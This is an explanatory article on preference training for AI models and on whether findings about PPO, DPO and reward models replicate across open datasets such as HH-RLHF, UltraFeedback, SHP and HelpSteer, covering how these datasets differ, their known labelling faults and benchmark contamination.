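# Do alignment findings hold across open preference datasets?

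## What is a preference dataset, and what would it mean for a finding to replicate?

Preference training is a stage in making AI chat assistants that follows pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text. In SFT, it learns from example answers to reply to a question instead of just continuing it. In preference training, developers adjust the resulting model, called the SFT model, using judgements about which of two responses is better.

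A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more responses and a judgement of which is better. Human judgements are expensive to collect, so much of the published research on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend) relies on a few public datasets, such as HH-RLHF, labelled by human annotators, and UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4. Researchers have concluded from experiments on such datasets that optimizing a model too hard against a learned measure of quality makes its responses worse, that one training algorithm outperforms another, and that preference training changes which requests a model refuses. They tend to present these conclusions as claims about language models in general, but if the experiments used a single dataset, a peculiarity of that dataset may explain the result.

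Most direct evidence on this question comes from models trained between 2022 and 2024 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version November 2026) treats preference training as one stage among several. Developers now also run large-scale reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and some finish by merging several specialist models into one. The basic mathematics of learning from preferences has changed much less than the overall training process.

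### One preference pair

Suppose a user asks, "My sourdough starter smells of nail polish remover. Should I throw it away?" An annotator compares two responses. Response A reads: "No. That smell usually means the starter is hungry. Feed it twice a day for a few days and it should fade. Throw it out only if you see mould or pink streaks." Response B reads: "Yes. A chemical smell means it is no longer safe."

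When the annotator picks A, the dataset stores a preference pair: the prompt, the chosen response (A) and the rejected response (B). It usually doesn't include the annotator's reasons. Response A is more accurate, but it is also more than three times as long, gives instructions, and is less cautious. Someone who cares about accuracy and someone who simply likes long answers would both choose A, producing the same record, so a model trained on thousands of such records could learn either preference.

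### From pairs to scores

One way to use the pair is to train a reward model, a model that gives any response a numerical score. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the part that predicts the next word with a part that outputs one number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

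Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and σ, the logistic function, turns any number into a probability. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of two points gives about 88%. The formula assumes that each response has a single hidden score that is the same for all annotators, so when two annotators disagree about the sourdough, the model treats their disagreement as chance.

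A reward model's predicted preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert points out that scores of 1 and 0 give the same prediction as scores of 101 and 100. A raw score of 3 therefore has no common meaning across reward models trained on different datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) dealt with this by shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting model's responses averaged zero.

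Training fits the scores to the recorded choices by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts them:

Loss(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) ) ]

The symbol x stands for the prompt, y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. E takes the average over all pairs in the dataset. The logarithm and the minus sign make the loss small when the model gives the recorded choice a high probability, and large when that probability is low. Suppose the annotator chose A, but the untrained reward model scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9. The model then gives A a 38% probability of being chosen, and the loss on this pair is 0.97. Training raises A's score relative to B's, and once A leads by a full point the loss has dropped to 0.31. Training also changes the scores of responses that no annotator has read. This lets the reward model score new text, which is its purpose,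 but it also carries the dataset's accidental regularities over to that text.

### Training against the scores with PPO

With a reward model in hand, developers can train the policy, their name for the language model that produces the responses. The classic method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and PPO makes the words that led to a better score than expected more probable and the others less so, in small limited steps. The goal is to

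maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy, y is a response that the policy itself has just written to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for it. The reference model π_ref is usually the SFT model, frozen in its original state. The second term is a penalty for moving away from that starting point, and the number β sets how much the penalty weighs against the score.

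The penalty uses the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the reference model's:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

In this formula, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model writes that response, and the average is over responses that the policy writes. Two identical models have a divergence of zero.

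In the sourdough example, suppose that during training the policy writes a new response C, longer and friendlier than A, and the reward model scores it at 2.0. Suppose also that C has become about 400 times as probable as it was under the SFT model, so the difference of the logarithms is about 6. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves C with a reward of 1.7, and training will favour it. With β = 0.5, the penalty is 3, which is more than C's score, and the policy does better to stay with responses that were already probable under the SFT model. The lower value is realistic, since *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used it in most of its PPO runs.

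Developers want the penalty because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to its training data. If the policy's outputs drift far from that data, the reward model's score can keep rising while true quality falls, an effect known as overoptimization.

### Best-of-n

A reward model can also improve responses without any training of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user receives the winner:

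y_best = the response with the largest r(x, y_i), for i = 1, …, n

Here y_i is the i-th response, and n controls how strongly the reward model influences the output. Ivison and colleagues used n = 16 to compare reward models and gave each model the same 16 responses, so only the scores could make the results differ.

Picking winners shifts the distribution of responses just as training does, and researchers commonly calculate the shift as

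KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives about 1.8 for n = 16 and about 5.9 for n = 1,000, but it can greatly overstate the true divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains a case in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large n becomes, while the formula's value grows without limit. This can happen when a model has only two possible replies to a prompt, each with probability one half, because selection can at most make one reply certain, which is a divergence of log 2.

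Even where the formula is accurate, KL divergence is not a sound basis for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence to reach a similar improvement, and they advised against using it to compare the two methods. Using it to compare one method across datasets is safer.

### Training on the pairs themselves with DPO

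Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the same objective that PPO pursues and asked what the perfect solution would look like. For any reward r, the policy that maximizes the objective is

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This takes the reference model's probability for each response and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Nobody can calculate it in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But the equation can also run the other way, from policy to reward:

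r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same Z(x) term, so subtraction removes it. What remains goes straight into the reward-model loss:

Loss(π) = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x) ) − β · log( π(y_r | x) / π_ref(y_r | x) ) ) ]

The symbols have the same meanings as before, but the policy π now also serves as the reward model. Its implied score for a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began. As in the PPO objective, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

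Suppose the SFT model gives response A in the sourdough pair a log-probability of −60 and response B one of −20 (short texts are more probable). After some DPO training, the figures are −56 and −26. A has gained 4 and B has lost 6, a difference of 10. With β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is 1, and the model now gives the annotator's choice of A a probability of 73%, as in the reward-model example.

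DPO needs much less memory and training time than PPO. PPO must keep four models in memory, while DPO needs only two (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, training a 13-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback took three days with PPO and nine hours with DPO.

### Fresh responses and stored ones

In theory, PPO and DPO have the same objective, but they learn from different responses. PPO learns from on-policy data, which are responses newly sampled from the policy (the model being trained), such as response C, which no annotator saw. Standard DPO learns only from the stored responses A and B.

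The derivation of DPO does not remove this difference. Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure that begins by sampling both responses from the reference model. They add that in practice one would rather reuse public datasets, whose responses often come from different models. They suggest that developers without access to the original model first fine-tune their own on the chosen responses, which brings it closer to the data.

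A gap between the stored responses and the policy's own can do harm, because the DPO loss depends only on how much the chosen response gains relative to the rejected one. In the sourdough example, A gained 4 and B lost 6. If A had lost 2 and B had lost 12, the loss would have been the same, but both responses would have become less probable. That probability must go to other responses, and the dataset doesn't determine which.

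*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small counterexample. There are three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two with equal probability and never gives the third. The dataset contains one pair, in which the first response is preferred to the second. A policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% minimizes the DPO loss, since it never gives the rejected response. PPO's objective rules this policy out because the penalty for giving a response that the reference model never gives is infinite.

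Real language models give almost no text a probability of exactly zero, so outside the counterexample the difference is one of degree. Xu and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight responses, where DPO raised the probability of one response that the data did not cover from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept PPO from following it. Dataset coverage therefore matters for both methods, because a reward model can mislead PPO by scoring new text wrongly, and DPO can shift probability to responses that no pair constrains. There is little reason to expect the two problems to be equally severe on every dataset.

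Developers can narrow the difference by sampling new pairs from their own model, having them judged, and running DPO on those. Xu and colleagues tested such an iterative version, and Lambert describes an open training recipe, Tülu 3, whose preference stage used about a million on-policy pairs. Results for DPO on stored pairs therefore may not hold for DPO on newly sampled ones.

### Rerunning a study and repeating it on new data

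Researchers can check a finding in two ways. The first is to retrain the model using the original code and dataset. A match shows that the reported numbers are sound, but it doesn't show whether the dataset was unusual. The second is to apply the same method to a different dataset.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) calls a result reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives it again, replicable if the same analysis of different data does, and generalisable if it holds when both the data and the analysis change. The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) likewise ties replicability to studies that each obtained their own data. A finding therefore replicates across preference datasets if the same method produces it again on a different dataset.

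Pineau and colleagues assume that the new data come from a similar distribution or were collected in a similar way, as when a psychologist recruits a second group of volunteers. But HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback differ in both respects. If a finding holds on one and fails on the other, the original claim may be false, or it may be true only within limits that nobody had noticed.

Nosek and Errington (2020) argue in *What is replication?* that a study counts as a replication only if either outcome would change one's confidence in the original claim. By this standard, what a failure on a new dataset means depends on how the claim was worded. If the claim is "PPO outperforms DPO", with no dataset mentioned, a contrary result on any reasonable dataset counts against it. A trial on UltraFeedback would not count against the narrower claim "PPO outperforms DPO on HH-RLHF" and would test only how far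 it extends. A title or abstract that leaves out the dataset makes the broader claim.

Nosek and Errington's example of a hidden limit is Otto Loewi's experiment on frogs, which showed that nerves signal by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to replicate it failed until physiologists realized that Loewi had used winter frogs and the others had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. Loewi's finding was right, but reproducing it depended on the season. Reproducing an alignment finding may similarly depend on the preference dataset.

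### Four grades of replication

Replication is often a matter of degree. The National Academies ask researchers to say beforehand which feature of a result they care about, such as its direction or size, because the verdict can depend on that choice. They cite a project that repeated 100 psychology studies, in which 36% of the repeats gave a statistically significant result. A second team instead checked whether the original effect lay within the repeat's margin of error, and put the success rate at 77%.

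For findings about preference training, four grades are useful.

- **Same direction.** The effect has the same sign on each dataset: PPO comes out ahead of DPO, or refusals go up. Much machine-learning usage asks for little more than this. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) describes replicability as "qualitatively similar results".
- **Similar size.** The effect is also about as large, given the uncertainty of the measurements. A developer who must decide whether PPO is worth eight times the training time needs this grade.
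- **Same ranking of methods.** When a study compares three or more methods, they finish in the same order.
- **Same underlying cause.** The effect arises for the same reason on each dataset.

These kinds of replication are not strictly ordered from weaker to stronger. The ranking of methods can stay the same while the gaps between them change a lot, and two effects of equal size can have different causes.

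The comparison of PPO and DPO by Ivison and colleagues shows how a finding can meet one grade of replication but not another. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter SFT model with each algorithm on five datasets, using the same labelled pairs for both, and averaged the results over six categories of tests, from factual knowledge to safety. The SFT model scored 56.8 before this training.

| Preference dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO minus DPO |
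|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 |

PPO leads in every row, so the finding replicates in direction. But its advantage is twelve times as large on UltraFeedback as on HH-RLHF, so the finding does not replicate in size. Someone who had studied only HH-RLHF would probably have called the algorithms equal. Even the direction is less certain than the table suggests, because Ivison and colleagues give no error margins for the individual scores, and a lead of 0.1 could easily be noise. They do report that PPO's average advantage across all the datasets is statistically significant.

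The ranking also changes across datasets when it includes the SFT model, which has had no preference training. By average score, both algorithms improve on the SFT model on HH-RLHF, Nectar and UltraFeedback. On StackExchange, DPO falls just below it, and on Chatbot Arena both algorithms score below it.

The cause of an effect is harder to read from such a table than its direction or size. PPO has the same 1.2-point advantage over DPO in two rows, but quite possibly for different reasons. On UltraFeedback, PPO scored higher than DPO in five of the six categories and was practically level on safety. On Chatbot Arena, PPO scored 12.1 points higher on safety but lower in four of the other five categories. Without the safety tests, PPO would have scored about 0.9 points lower than DPO on the Arena data.

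Researchers outside alignment have drawn similar distinctions. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) separates agreement in outcome from agreement in interpretation, which can hold even when the numbers differ. Work on medical data shows most clearly why the cause of a result matters. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) warns that a result without what it calls conceptual replicability may depend on unobserved aspects of how the data were produced, which will not recur when a hospital uses the model. The equivalent in preference training would be a safety result that actually depends on the length of the chosen responses.

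To establish a common cause, a researcher has to change only the suspected property, for example by having a second judge relabel the same responses. Swapping one public dataset for another changes the prompts, the responses, the judges and often the number of pairs all at once.

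## How do the open preference datasets differ?

Open preference datasets have the same basic format, but their prompts and judgments come from very different sources. A prompt may be a Reddit post about baking, an attempt to get a chatbot to plan a robbery, or an exercise from an older language benchmark. The judge may be an anonymous voter, a paid software engineer or GPT-4. The table describes the datasets that are used repeatedly in research on preference training.

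| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Judge | Form of judgement | Pairs | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful part | Crowdworkers asking for help | Anthropic models, mostly with 52 billion parameters | The same crowdworkers | More helpful of two | About 118,000 | MIT |
| HH-RLHF, harmless part | Crowdworkers trying to provoke harm | The same family of models | The same crowdworkers | More harmful of two | About 44,000 | MIT |
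| SHP | Reddit users, in 18 forums | Reddit users | Reddit users | Votes | 93,301 or 198,556 after filtering | Reddit's terms |
| StackExchange | Users of question-and-answer sites | Users of the same sites | Users of the same sites | Votes | 500,000 in a common sample | CC BY-SA |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors to a site for comparing chatbots | Various chatbots | The same visitors | Better of two, or a tie | 20,465 after filtering | CC BY (prompts), CC BY-NC (responses) |
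| Chatbot Arena (2024) | As above | As above | As above | As above | 34,269 after filtering | Apache 2.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (30K version) | Safety-oriented questions from its makers | Open chatbots | Human annotators | One verdict on helpfulness, one on safety | 26,874 after filtering | CC BY-NC |
| UltraFeedback | Six existing collections | 17 models, four per prompt | GPT-4 | 1 to 5 on four qualities, plus an overall score | 340,025 or about 61,000 | MIT |
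| Nectar | Existing collections | Various models | GPT-4 | Ranking | 180,099 | Apache 2.0 |
| HelpSteer | People and templates | One Nvidia model, up to four per prompt | Paid annotators | 0 to 4 on five qualities | 37,131 or 9,270 | CC BY |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | ChatGPT users | Various models | 3–5 paid annotators | −3 to +3 | 9,125 | CC BY |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | ChatGPT users | 17 models, two per prompt | 3–5 paid annotators | −3 to +3 | 40,476 | CC BY |

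Some datasets have two counts in the table because research groups filtered the data or formed the pairs differently. All the licences except CC BY-NC allow commercial use in principle, though Reddit's terms set their own conditions.

### Human judges, with and without instructions

Anthropic built HH-RLHF by paying crowdworkers to chat with its early models. At each turn, the worker picked one of two replies, and the conversation continued from there. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes two versions of the task. For the helpful part, workers asked for advice or help with a text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which training then treats as the rejected response.

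Because each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, helpful conversations tended to get better as they went on and harmless ones tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others not to copy the design. They also found that a reward model trained mainly on one part did much worse than chance on the other. An experiment on the helpful part alone therefore uses very different data from an experiment on both parts, but a paper could call either dataset HH-RLHF. The copy that Ivison and colleagues used has 158,530 pairs, while the copy in *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) has 115,396, about the size of the helpful part.

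The helpful and harmless parts also differ in where their responses came from. About 52,000 of the helpful comparisons use responses that an earlier reward model picked by best-of-n, usually from 16 candidates, and another 22,000 use responses from models trained with reinforcement learning. Only about 2,000 of the harmless comparisons use responses improved in either way. If models trained on the two parts behave differently, response quality may be part of the reason.

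Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They checked the quality of the workers' writing but not of their judgments, and early on about 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data. For HelpSteer3-Preference, released in 2025, Nvidia instead gave annotators written guidelines. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part. Those who judged code had worked as software engineers, and those who judged science questions held relevant degrees. Three to five people independently compared each pair of responses and gave a short reason for each choice.

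Nvidia's scale runs from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). Each published label is the rounded average of the three annotations that agree best. Nvidia removed samples where those three differed by more than two points. Anthropic's interface also recorded how strongly workers preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues used this only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal.

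Ratings on the same scale are not necessarily comparable. Scale AI's annotators labeled the general, science and code parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and their labels cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. Another contractor, Translated, handled the multilingual part, where the most common labels are near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. If labels can differ this much under one company's guidelines, a "strong preference" in one dataset is unlikely to mean the same as in another.

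Chatbot Arena's judges are visitors to the site, who type whatever they like, see replies from two chatbots and vote without guidelines. In longer exchanges, the two conversations diverge after the first turn, but visitors vote on the whole exchange, so Ivison and colleagues kept only single-turn exchanges. They also dropped ties.

PKU-SafeRLHF has separate verdicts on helpfulness and safety for each pair. A response can win on one and lose on the other, so researchers must decide which verdict determines the chosen response. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF are the only datasets in the table with a part devoted to harm. Safety conversations were not deliberately included in UltraFeedback, and Nvidia filtered potentially unsafe material out of HelpSteer3-Preference. This matters for claims about refusals, because training on UltraFeedback may change how often a model refuses even if few of the pairs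 are about whether to refuse.

### Votes as preferences

SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) takes posts from Reddit forums such as askbaking, askengineers and changemyview. It pairs two comments on the same post, and the comment with more votes is the chosen response. StackExchange does the same with answers on question-and-answer sites.

Unlike workers paid to compare two responses, people who vote on a comment may not have read the one it is later paired with, and nobody tells them what to reward. They may like a comment because it is correct, because it is funny or because they agree with it. But a large gap in votes reflects many people's opinions rather than one worker's, and the size of the gap gives researchers a crude measure of confidence. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) kept an SHP pair only if one comment had more than twice the score of the other, and took at most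 five pairs from each post.

People wrote both responses in each SHP pair, so the text is less like what the policy would write than chatbot replies are. This matters for DPO, which trains directly on the stored responses. For this reason, a result from UltraFeedback might not hold on SHP even if SHP's voters and UltraFeedback's GPT-4 judge had the same preferences.

### GPT-4 as the judge

UltraFeedback's creators wanted a larger and more varied dataset than they could afford to have people label. They drew 63,967 prompts from six collections. Ivison and colleagues count 20,939 prompts from FLAN (older language tasks rewritten as instructions), 19,948 from ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered), 10,000 from Evol-Instruct (instructions that a language model made harder step by step) and 9,929 from UltraChat (synthetic dialogues). Another 2,339 come from FalseQA, whose questions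 contain false assumptions, and 811 from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions.

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. They gave each model a randomly chosen principle to follow, to make the responses more varied. GPT-4 then rated the four responses together, scoring each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In a separate step, it critiqued each response on its own and gave it an overall score.

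A single judge applies one standard across the dataset, but its biases also affect all the data. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. GPT-4 judges the responses in UltraFeedback and is also one of the 17 models that wrote them.

UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels clearly overlap with human preferences. Cui and colleagues trained a reward model on UltraFeedback alone, and it predicted the human choice in 66.7% of pairs from HH-RLHF's helpful part and 68.4% of pairs from SHP, where guessing would give 50%. When they added three human-labelled datasets to the training data, including SHP and the helpful part of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose to 71.0% and 73.7%. The improvement suggests that GPT-4's labels don't capture something that crowdworkers and Reddit voters reward, although more training data of any kind might have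 helped. Accuracy was still well below 100%, partly because human labels are noisy.

The choice of judge also affects how a dataset can be used. UltraFeedback carries an MIT licence, but OpenAI's terms of use can restrict commercial use of data that GPT-4 labelled. Nvidia avoided this problem by keeping ChatGPT's text out of HelpSteer3-Preference, and in longer conversations it replaced ChatGPT's earlier turns with text from other models.

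### One verdict or several ratings

HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena record only one overall judgment per comparison, whereas UltraFeedback and the original HelpSteer contain ratings for separate qualities. HelpSteer's annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Researchers who don't want to reward long answers can leave out the verbosity rating, as Ivison and colleagues did. HelpSteer2 also began with ratings, and Nvidia later added direct comparisons as HelpSteer2-Preference.

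Ivison and colleagues concluded that averaging a response's separate ratings tends to work better than using an overall judgement. After DPO on 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, which has separate ratings, their model averaged 58.0 on their tests. It averaged 58.1 with HH-RLHF, which has overall judgements and 17 times as many pairs. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and judges. UltraFeedback allows a better test because it has both kinds of score for the same responses. Pairs formed from the averaged ratings gave 61.0, and pairs formed from the overall score gave 60.3.

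Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using separate ratings instead of one overall score. Cui and colleagues note that GPT-4 saw all four responses together when it gave the separate ratings, but only one at a time when it gave the overall score. Seeing the responses together may have made its standard more consistent.

### How ratings become pairs

Standard reward models and standard DPO need pairs, so someone has to convert the ratings into pairs. Suppose UltraFeedback contained the sourdough question from the previous section and GPT-4 had given four responses the following invented scores.

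| Response | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.50 | 7 |
| Detailed | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4.25 | 8 |
| Brief | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.25 | 6 |
| Wrong | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 | 2 |

One rule compares the means and keeps every pair except ties. Four responses make six possible pairs. Detailed and Brief are tied, so five pairs remain:

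- Careful is preferred to Detailed, Brief and Wrong.
- Detailed is preferred to Wrong.
- Brief is preferred to Wrong.

Another rule takes the response with the highest overall score as the chosen one and picks one of the others at random as the rejected one. This produces only one pair, with Detailed as the chosen response. One time in three, the rejected response will be Careful, so Detailed is labeled as better than Careful. The first rule gives the opposite label from the same GPT-4 scores.

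Cui and colleagues used the means and obtained 340,025 pairs for their reward model. Four responses to each of 63,967 prompts would give 383,802 pairs, so about 11% are missing, presumably because of ties. They also included the size of the gap between two ratings in the reward model's loss, so training pushed the model's scores for the two responses further apart when the gap was large. A release with only chosen and rejected responses doesn't include the size of that gap.

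HelpSteer also yields different numbers of pairs depending on how it is processed, though on a smaller scale. Dong and colleagues formed all pairs with unequal scores, removed some unreliable ones and had 37,131 left. Ivison and colleagues averaged four of the five ratings and got 9,270 pairs.

### Faults, fixes and versions

In 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found an error in UltraFeedback's overall scores. Its staff read the highest-scoring responses and saw that some had the maximum score of 10 alongside a critique that called the response very poor. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* reports about 2,000 problematic examples. In the sourdough example, this kind of error would give Wrong a score of 10 and make it the chosen response.

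Argilla reported the bug and built a new version of the dataset from the mean ratings, which the bug had not affected. The chosen response changed for about half of the prompts. The 2,000 faulty scores would affect only about 3% of prompts even if each belonged to a different prompt, so most of the changes must come from the switch to a different rule for choosing responses, including how it handles ties.

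Argilla then trained Notus on the new pairs, using the same SFT model and recipe as Zephyr-7B, an earlier open model trained on pairs from the overall scores. Notus won 91.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as the judge, and Zephyr won 90.6%. On MT-Bench, another chat benchmark, Zephyr scored 7.34 and Notus scored 7.30. So changing half of the chosen responses hardly affected these scores. Many of the changes may have replaced one response with another of similar quality. The benchmarks may also be too coarse to detect the difference, or models may learn the same broad lesson about style from both rules.

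The second known fault is that UltraFeedback contains questions from a test, TruthfulQA. The Hugging Face user natolambert warned in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA* that this probably gives models trained on the dataset an unrealistic boost. Cui and colleagues state that they included all of TruthfulQA's questions. They searched for overlaps with three other test sets, removed 48 samples and advised researchers to check any other test sets themselves. Argilla was unaware of the problem when it trained Notus and later conceded that the TruthfulQA results for both Notus and Zephyr were probably inaccurate. The labels may also contain information about the correct answers, because Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA partly for its reference answers, which would help GPT-4 judge honesty.

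UltraFeedback's gains in truthfulness scores seem to come from the rest of the data, however, rather than from the overlap. Ivison and colleagues used a copy without the TruthfulQA prompts, and DPO on the averaged ratings still raised their model's TruthfulQA score from 56.6 to 69.3. Training on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts alone lowered the starting score slightly, to 55.7. TruthfulQA scores from models trained on the original version are still unreliable, because nobody can tell how much the overlap contributed to them.

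Argilla's successive versions of UltraFeedback are all still available. Hugging Face's *preference datasets for dpo* lists three: the first uses the mean ratings, the second also removes the TruthfulQA prompts, and the third pairs each chosen response with every rejected response instead of one picked at random. In a paper, "trained on UltraFeedback" could therefore refer to at least five datasets, including the original data and the pairs used to train Zephyr.

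Differences between preference datasets can change results by as much as the effects researchers want to measure. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, the choice between UltraFeedback's averaged ratings and its overall scores made an average difference of 0.7 points. PPO's average advantage over DPO, across five datasets, was also 0.7 points. Someone comparing published PPO and DPO results could mistake one effect for the other if they didn't check which version of UltraFeedback was used for each.

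Sampling and filtering cause similar problems in other datasets. In the StackExchange result from the previous section, DPO scored just below the SFT model with a sample of 60,908 pairs. With 500,000 pairs, it scored one point above the SFT model. Dong and colleagues filtered SHP using the same rule as Cui and colleagues but kept 93,301 pairs, while Cui and colleagues kept 198,556. Dong and colleagues also removed low-quality samples, but they estimate that these made up only about a tenth of their data overall, so the stated rules don't explain the gap.

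### Datasets with common ancestors

If a finding holds on two datasets, the second success is strong evidence only if the datasets are reasonably independent. Many are not.

ShareGPT is the most common shared source of prompts. It supplied the prompts for HelpSteer2-Preference and for the code and multilingual parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, and almost a third of UltraFeedback's. Nvidia took the remaining HelpSteer3 prompts from WildChat, a larger and later collection of ChatGPT conversations, to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback and Nectar are more alike, since they draw on several of the same collections and GPT-4 judged both. A finding that holds on both may therefore depend on GPT-4's judgments. Nectar also takes prompts from HH-RLHF.

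SHP-2, the enlarged version of SHP, contains StackExchange material, so it overlaps with the StackExchange dataset. Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, both from late 2024, combine existing datasets. Wang and colleagues list HelpSteer2 among these datasets.

Reward models can also be trained on several datasets. UltraRM, the main reward model that Cui and colleagues released with UltraFeedback, was trained on 749,702 pairs, 45% of them from UltraFeedback. The rest came from SHP, the helpful part of HH-RLHF and a set of summaries. HH-RLHF is therefore not a new source of data for testing UltraRM.

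A reward model used to check a dataset's labels may have been trained on that same dataset. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a reward model from Dong and colleagues to test whether the chosen responses in five datasets were better than the rejected ones. That model's training data included two of the five datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. However, Djuhera and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with another reward model and obtained similar results.

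Overlap can also arise before preference training, during supervised fine-tuning. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned their model on ShareGPT and Evol-Instruct, so it had already been trained on many of the prompts in UltraFeedback. Training and evaluation also overlap when a model trained on GPT-4's preferences is tested on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge.

HH-RLHF, SHP and UltraFeedback come closest to providing independent tests of a finding, because they differ in the source of their prompts, the kind of writer who produced the responses and the kind of judge who chose between them. These differences also make it hard to tell why a finding holds on one dataset but not another. UltraFeedback has two sets of scores for the same responses, so researchers can test whether a finding holds when only the labels change.

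### What researchers use in 2025 and 2026

UltraFeedback has stayed in use longer than most datasets of its generation. In November 2025, Djuhera and colleagues chose five datasets because they appear often in papers and on data-sharing sites: UltraFeedback, HelpSteer, the coding dataset Code-Preference-Pairs, and two general-purpose mixtures, TuluDPO and ORPO. HH-RLHF and SHP are not among them, but the study covers only datasets for DPO and does not examine reward-model research.

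*Helpful or Safe?* (2026) describes UltraFeedback as still widely used and questions what its labels mean. The common version reduces GPT-4's four ratings to one chosen and one rejected response, so when helpfulness and safety conflict, the label has to favour one of them.

Newer human-labelled datasets have produced better reward models. Wang and colleagues criticize HH-RLHF for its simple prompts, limited quality control and responses from models that were weak by the standards of May 2025. Their reward models trained on HelpSteer3-Preference scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests how well reward models distinguish good responses from bad ones. This was about 10 points higher than the best earlier result Wang and colleagues cite.

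## How noisy are the labels, and does the noise change results?

Researchers call a preference label noisy when it differs from the label that a better judge would have given. In the sourdough pair, an annotator who means to pick A but clicks on B produces a noisy label. Another annotator might pick B because she would rather throw food away than risk an upset stomach. Her label reflects her actual view, but it looks the same in the dataset as the misclick, so anyone who cleans the data risks deleting real differences of opinion along with the errors.

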